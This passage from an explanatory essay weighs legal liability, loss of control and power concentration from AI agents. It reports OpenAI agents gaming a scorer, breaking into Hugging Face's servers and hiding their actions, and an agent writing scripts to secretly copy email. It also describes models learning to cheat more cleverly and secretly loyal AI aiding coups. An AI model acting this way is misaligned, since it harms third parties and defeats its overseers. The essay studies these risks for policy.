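The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, presents the same difficulty. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 can sue. Dickinson Wright considers intent hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

### Who visits Amazon when an AI does the shopping

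In August 2026 *Amazon v. Perplexity* became the first case in which a federal appeals court decided who "accesses" a website when an AI agent navigates it for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. If a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon objected, tried to block the assistant, and sued. In March a judge temporarily banned Perplexity's shopping tools from the site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

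The appeal judges found the old statute hard to apply. One of them asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court lifted the ban. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges traced each connection and found that only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, never Perplexity's servers. The judges also rejected the idea that Perplexity had entered Amazon through the assistant. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

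The judges were cautious partly because people can go to prison under the same statute, and Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers criminals. They reached the same result under California's computer crime law, but left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

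In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate their access through its terms of service, so Amazon might sue them instead. A shopper who asks for batteries could then be held responsible for the visit, although Perplexity's servers determined the clicks.

The ruling's reasoning counts against OpenAI because there was no outside user in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents, so if they too were tools, OpenAI was the only one using them. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid connecting their own computers directly to other people's, and OpenAI had no customer's computer in between. LASST would still have to prove knowledge, and California's courts need not follow a federal court's interpretation of a state law.

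The judges thought Amazon had offered little evidence that the assistant created security risks. Bristows, a British law firm, points out that the attack on Hugging Face happened after the hearing and wonders whether it would have changed the judges' analysis.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators want to change the requirement of intent. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, under the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer that failed to put reasonable safeguards in place would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US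 attorney general and the states could sue to stop offenders.

Prosecutors would then have to prove what the developer knew about the agent's abilities, but not that the developer meant to attack anyone. OpenAI could hardly deny such knowledge, because ExploitGym exists to measure hacking ability. The dispute would be about whether OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring were reasonable. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by never testing its models.

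The bill is less clear about businesses that run agents. In MeriTalk's summary, they would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, but a tool cannot be reckless any more than it can have intent. Hawley's own description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, makes more sense. He would hold users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

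Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. At a hearing he chaired the day before the announcement, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies rely on other AI systems to watch the agents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). If Painter is right, a reasonable safeguard can't mean a person watching every agent. Juries would have to judge, with expert help, whether one AI system was good enough at monitoring another.

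The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. By then Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorney general wants a court to, among other things, bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

### Contracts that pass on the cost

Dickinson Wright also reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The neighbour with the flooded flat never signed those terms, so they do not stop her from suing the developer, though they may determine who ultimately pays.

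Suppose a jury awards her $9,000, assigning $6,000 of it to the developer and $3,000 to the property manager. If the terms require the manager to reimburse the developer, and a court enforces them, he pays the whole $9,000, even though he could not have inspected or retrained the model. A small business would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, protecting the developer as the operator protected Uber.

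Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small firm may only be able to choose whether to use the agent and how much access to give it.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU has gone further than California for some victims. In 2024 it adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, and gave member states about two years to write it into national law. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

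Under these rules, the neighbour would have a good claim against the agent's developer even though the property manager had been careful. It is hard to argue that an agent that falsifies thermostat readings isn't defective, and reasonable care would not be a defence for the developer. The developer might avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that is much harder than showing that one company failed to foresee it.

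The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not companies' losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A parent whose childcare benefit arrives months late because of a risk score could not use it either, since her loss is only financial.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these other claims. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for cases in which the victim has to prove fault. Once the victim had done so, courts could often have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each member state's law.

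American courts may reach a similar result case by case. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025.

### What a judgment reveals about control

Strict liability would get the neighbour her money without a long inquiry into who could have prevented the flood, so the public may learn little about why the agent tampered with the thermostats. It can also make a developer pay when there is a true responsibility gap, in which case the payment would not be evidence that anyone had control.

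A negligence case requires more investigation because the court has to establish what the defendant knew and could have done. The exceptions in AB 316 still allow this inquiry in California, but a settlement can end it early, as one did after the Tempe crash.

A company can also win in court even if it had control. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, but a judge might still dismiss LASST's suit because the group owned none of the servers, or because nobody at OpenAI knew where the agents had gone. If the case goes ahead, LASST can ask for internal records of how staff handled that alert and the restart on 7 July, which the outside investigation did not cover.

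## Whether institutions can lose control of the systems they deploy

A court can order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other companies' systems, but the order helps only if OpenAI can obey it. Stuart Russell doubts that people can stay in charge of much more powerful machines. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents.

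A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for days in July, but it could still stop them once its staff understood what was happening. The public can also lose control of a company that has full control of its software.

### AI as normal technology

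In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that control will stay with people and organisations. They put AI in the same class as electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says the transformation will take decades and that people have a lot of collective say in it.

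In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, or training systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing but want to keep more capable systems from gaining power. For instance, a company can give a system only the access it needs and have it shut off automatically if it crosses a set limit. They doubt that requiring a person to approve every action works well, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them.

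In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI systems, much as many factory workers now monitor machines. They expect market forces to drive this change, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most careful of the four companies they compare, did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and Uber faced market consequences only after its car had killed Elaine Herzberg.

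Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media differs from cars. A crash is easy to blame on a car, but harm from a feed is hard to trace to its ranking, so the company has less to lose. When Facebook changed its feed ranking in 2018, for example, it kept control of the weights throughout but had little commercial reason to correct them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, criticizes their claim that no AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. According to the reply, the claim is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, but the reply says the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. The reply counters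 that AI has also far surpassed people at predicting protein structures, where speed was not the obstacle.

If a supervisor makes a system's results worse, a company that removes her will outcompete one that keeps her. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on market forces to keep people in control. But people could lose influence over means while still choosing the ends. In chess, for example, a person who cannot improve a computer's moves can still decide whether to play at all.

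### What changed after the break-ins

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think known methods of control, such as monitoring and restricted access, would have prevented the attack. But they do not regard control as a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest much more in it.

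They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last mistake damages their theory most, because they had expected the market to make companies careful. The attack on Hugging Face did not harm OpenAI's customers, so they had little reason to stop buying from OpenAI.

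The 2025 essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. OpenAI rewarded its agents for whatever passed an automatic scorer, and they were effective enough to take over another company's servers.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they were also right to expect AI to develop without sudden jumps, which would give people time to react. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

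But the incidents that become public are the ones that agents failed to hide. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, Paul Christiano (2026) explains why this could get worse. Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If he is right, a company that trains away each visible fault may make the next one harder to see. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That figure is a personal judgement, but researchers can test his claim about cheating by penalising it and checking whether models still cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

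A company can also see what a system did without knowing why. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects but is not certain that the cause was a safeguard, training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

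Whether an institution can stop a system depends on where it runs. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026), Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the computers it runs on, and force their owner to switch them off. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face, but it had no trouble with the other two steps because it owned or rented the computers. Joseph expects that many future agents will have nobody who controls or answers for them. METR, however, judged that surviving a determined attempt at shutdown would take an agent well beyond the abilities it had seen.

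### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no machine rebels. The paper starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies and governments cannot function without human work.

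If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and governments can then drift towards whatever brings them money or power, and AI helps them pursue it more efficiently, even where it hurts people. The drift also spreads, since a company can spend its profits on political influence and use that influence to increase its profits. Eventually people may be unable to get resources or change what happens to them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

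Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's income as wages and spend most of it, so companies compete to feed, house and entertain them. AI then takes over most jobs, and wages fall to 10% of income. A power company that used to depend on households now earns far more from data centres, which can outbid households for electricity. Some families can no longer afford heating, although nobody intended this. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its rivals and may go bankrupt.

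The government could tax the AI companies, which people would still own, and share out the money so that households could outbid the data centres again. But everyone who has lost a job would then depend on the government, so it matters whether the government still needs them.

At present, governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A general strike threatens most of a government's budget if 80% of its revenue comes from taxes on people's wages and spending, but only 5% if the other 95% comes from taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think a government funded mainly by AI companies would have little reason to care whether its citizens were represented. It could also replace many of its officials with AI. BlueDot Impact's *gradual disempowerment summary* describes an imagined country that still holds elections, but whose AI bureaucracy has become too complicated for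 the winners to really change.

Robodebt supports part of this argument, because it saved money by doing without staff who would have noticed many of the false debts. But when Colleen Taylor, one of the remaining compliance officers, warned her superiors, nothing changed. An institution's dependence on human workers is therefore a weaker protection than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, at least where managers can ignore their staff.

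Oil-rich states are the nearest existing comparison to a heavily automated state, because both can raise money without relying on their citizens' work. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes will not necessarily stop serving them. However, Norway still needs its people for almost everything else, and a heavily automated state might not.

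### Resistance and recovery

The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology.

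Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote against it years before it could. This might slow AI down or cause a violent conflict. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", because the expectation of very powerful AI would cause it before the AI existed. If his objection is right, a quiet decline is less likely, but the future is not much safer.

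He is right that resistance matters. Robodebt ended after people took the government to court, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. But both schemes ran for years first, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a time when people have less to bargain with. Dockworkers can win a strike while the port needs them, but its operators can ignore them once machines unload the ships. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, and gradual change is dangerous partly because there is no obvious moment to resist it.

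Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing work to AI is not the same as losing control permanently. People may keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper describes the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to govern them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

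A growing gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may initially have been stronger than necessary, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Nobody can use the formula to calculate a risk, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. But it does show why figures about AI's growing abilities cannot settle the argument without evidence about control.

### Research that Claude leads

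In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic made the measurement itself, using its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in showing how capable they are.

Even if the figure is accurate, the people at Anthropic may have given up very little. Suppose staff lead 99 projects in February and Claude leads one. By August staff still lead 99 and Claude leads 35:

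February: 1 ÷ (99 + 1) = 1%

August: 35 ÷ (99 + 35) ≈ 26%

Claude's share has risen to 26%, although staff lead the same number of projects as before. The percentages would be the same if Claude had taken over a quarter of the projects that staff used to lead, but the company would then depend on Claude much more heavily.

*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists a less impressive result from the summer under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that people still have to judge whether the research is any good. It does not contradict Anthropic, since most work at an AI company is less open-ended than writing a new paper.

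A better test of control would be to take Claude away from some teams for a fortnight and see whether they could continue. If they kept working, but more slowly, Anthropic could still take the work back. If nobody on a team understood its own code any more, Anthropic would have lost an important part of its control, even if Claude had never disobeyed anyone.

### Coups with obedient machines

AI systems that obey perfectly are also dangerous. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could help a few people, such as the head of a government or an AI company, seize power. Past coups have needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could have refused or warned someone. A leader with enough obedient AI systems to do their work would need far fewer people.

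Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Suppose instead that 50 copies of one AI model do the officers' jobs. If all the copies respond the same way, and the model has a 95% chance of obeying, the coup has a 95% chance of getting the cooperation it needs. Real officers watch one another and often change sides together, so the figure for human officers is probably too low. But the example shows why replacing a divided chain of command with a model that has a single owner removes a protection.

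Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. An organisation's leaders could openly deploy AI loyal only to them. Someone could also secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users, or keep the most capable systems for himself. In each case the AI would have no goals of its own, so better control by its owner would leave the public worse off.

The main objection is that such a leader would first have to get AI into armies, police forces and ministries, which buy equipment slowly and have rivals who would notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption supports this objection, although they leave military AI out of their analysis. Rivals would also have their own AI, unless one company or government were far ahead.

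One remedy is to train models to refuse illegal orders, even from the people in charge. But such a model has to judge for itself what the law requires, and people who fear autonomous AI have good reason to be nervous about a system that overrules its owner. Outside auditors could check in advance which orders the model refuses, but their findings would be reliable only if the owner could not retrain the model afterward.

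### Institutions before AI

All these arguments rest on the assumption that people are normally in control. The political scientist Henry Farrell is less sure that they ever were. He, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models resemble markets and bureaucracies more than intelligent agents. A market reduces what millions of people know and want to a set of prices, and a bureaucracy reduces their lives to files and categories. Both are useful, but they leave a great deal out, and nobody fully understands or directs them.

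Wiener similarly called a corporation a machine made of flesh and blood. People did not need AI to adopt the Dutch rule of full repayment or to keep it for years. If institutions were already this hard to steer, some of the control that could be "lost" to AI is control most people never had.

But the people in a bureaucracy can leak a document or refuse an order. An AI agent can act much faster than a committee, and OpenAI's agents found methods that nobody at the company had thought of. The comparison with bureaucracies fits Robodebt well but not the attack on Hugging Face.

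### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before the break-ins.

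The experts rated each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected the five most severe risks to be dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The first two tied at 3.49. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

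In these figures, a "catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert who expected an expensive cyberattack could have given the same answer as one who expected a deadly pandemic. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators generally use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and say the percentages summarise beliefs rather than frequencies.

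The rankings do not clearly support either claim over the other. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from criminals who misuse AI as well as from systems that pursue the wrong objective, so its top ranking supports both. The centralisation of power fits the institutional claim much better. The experts still gave it and four other risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after practical countermeasures. Competition was not among the five, which suggests they thought a race between companies would be easier to restrain than a concentration of power.

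The experts considered the public and AI users most vulnerable, but held developers, governments and other rule-makers most responsible for reducing the risks. Facebook's users and Robodebt's victims also suffered from problems that other people could have fixed.

### Whether fear of autonomous AI is a distraction

Some critics say that warnings about autonomous AI draw attention away from harm that companies and governments are already doing. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says that the word "rogue" makes software sound human, which suits headlines but obscures many important issues. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully in their 2025 essay that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a machine takeover, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends.

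A minister who spends more time on superintelligence has less time for benefit claimants. But Australia's government ran Robodebt for four years, and it did not need fear of autonomous machines to distract the public.

Many remedies also serve both purposes. California's AB 316 applies to both feeds and agents. Access to a company's records would help outside researchers learn whether a ranking system harms its users and whether an agent has broken its instructions. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

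These concerns conflict when governments decide who may have powerful AI. Someone who mainly fears a machine takeover may want a few closely supervised companies to hold the best models, so that there are fewer places from which a model could escape. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would concentrate power, and they would rather make powerful AI widely available and strengthen defences against its misuse. They admit that if superintelligence is possible, their policy risks releasing it uncontrolled. Davidson's warning about coups counts against leaving the best models with a few companies unless outsiders can check whom the models obey.
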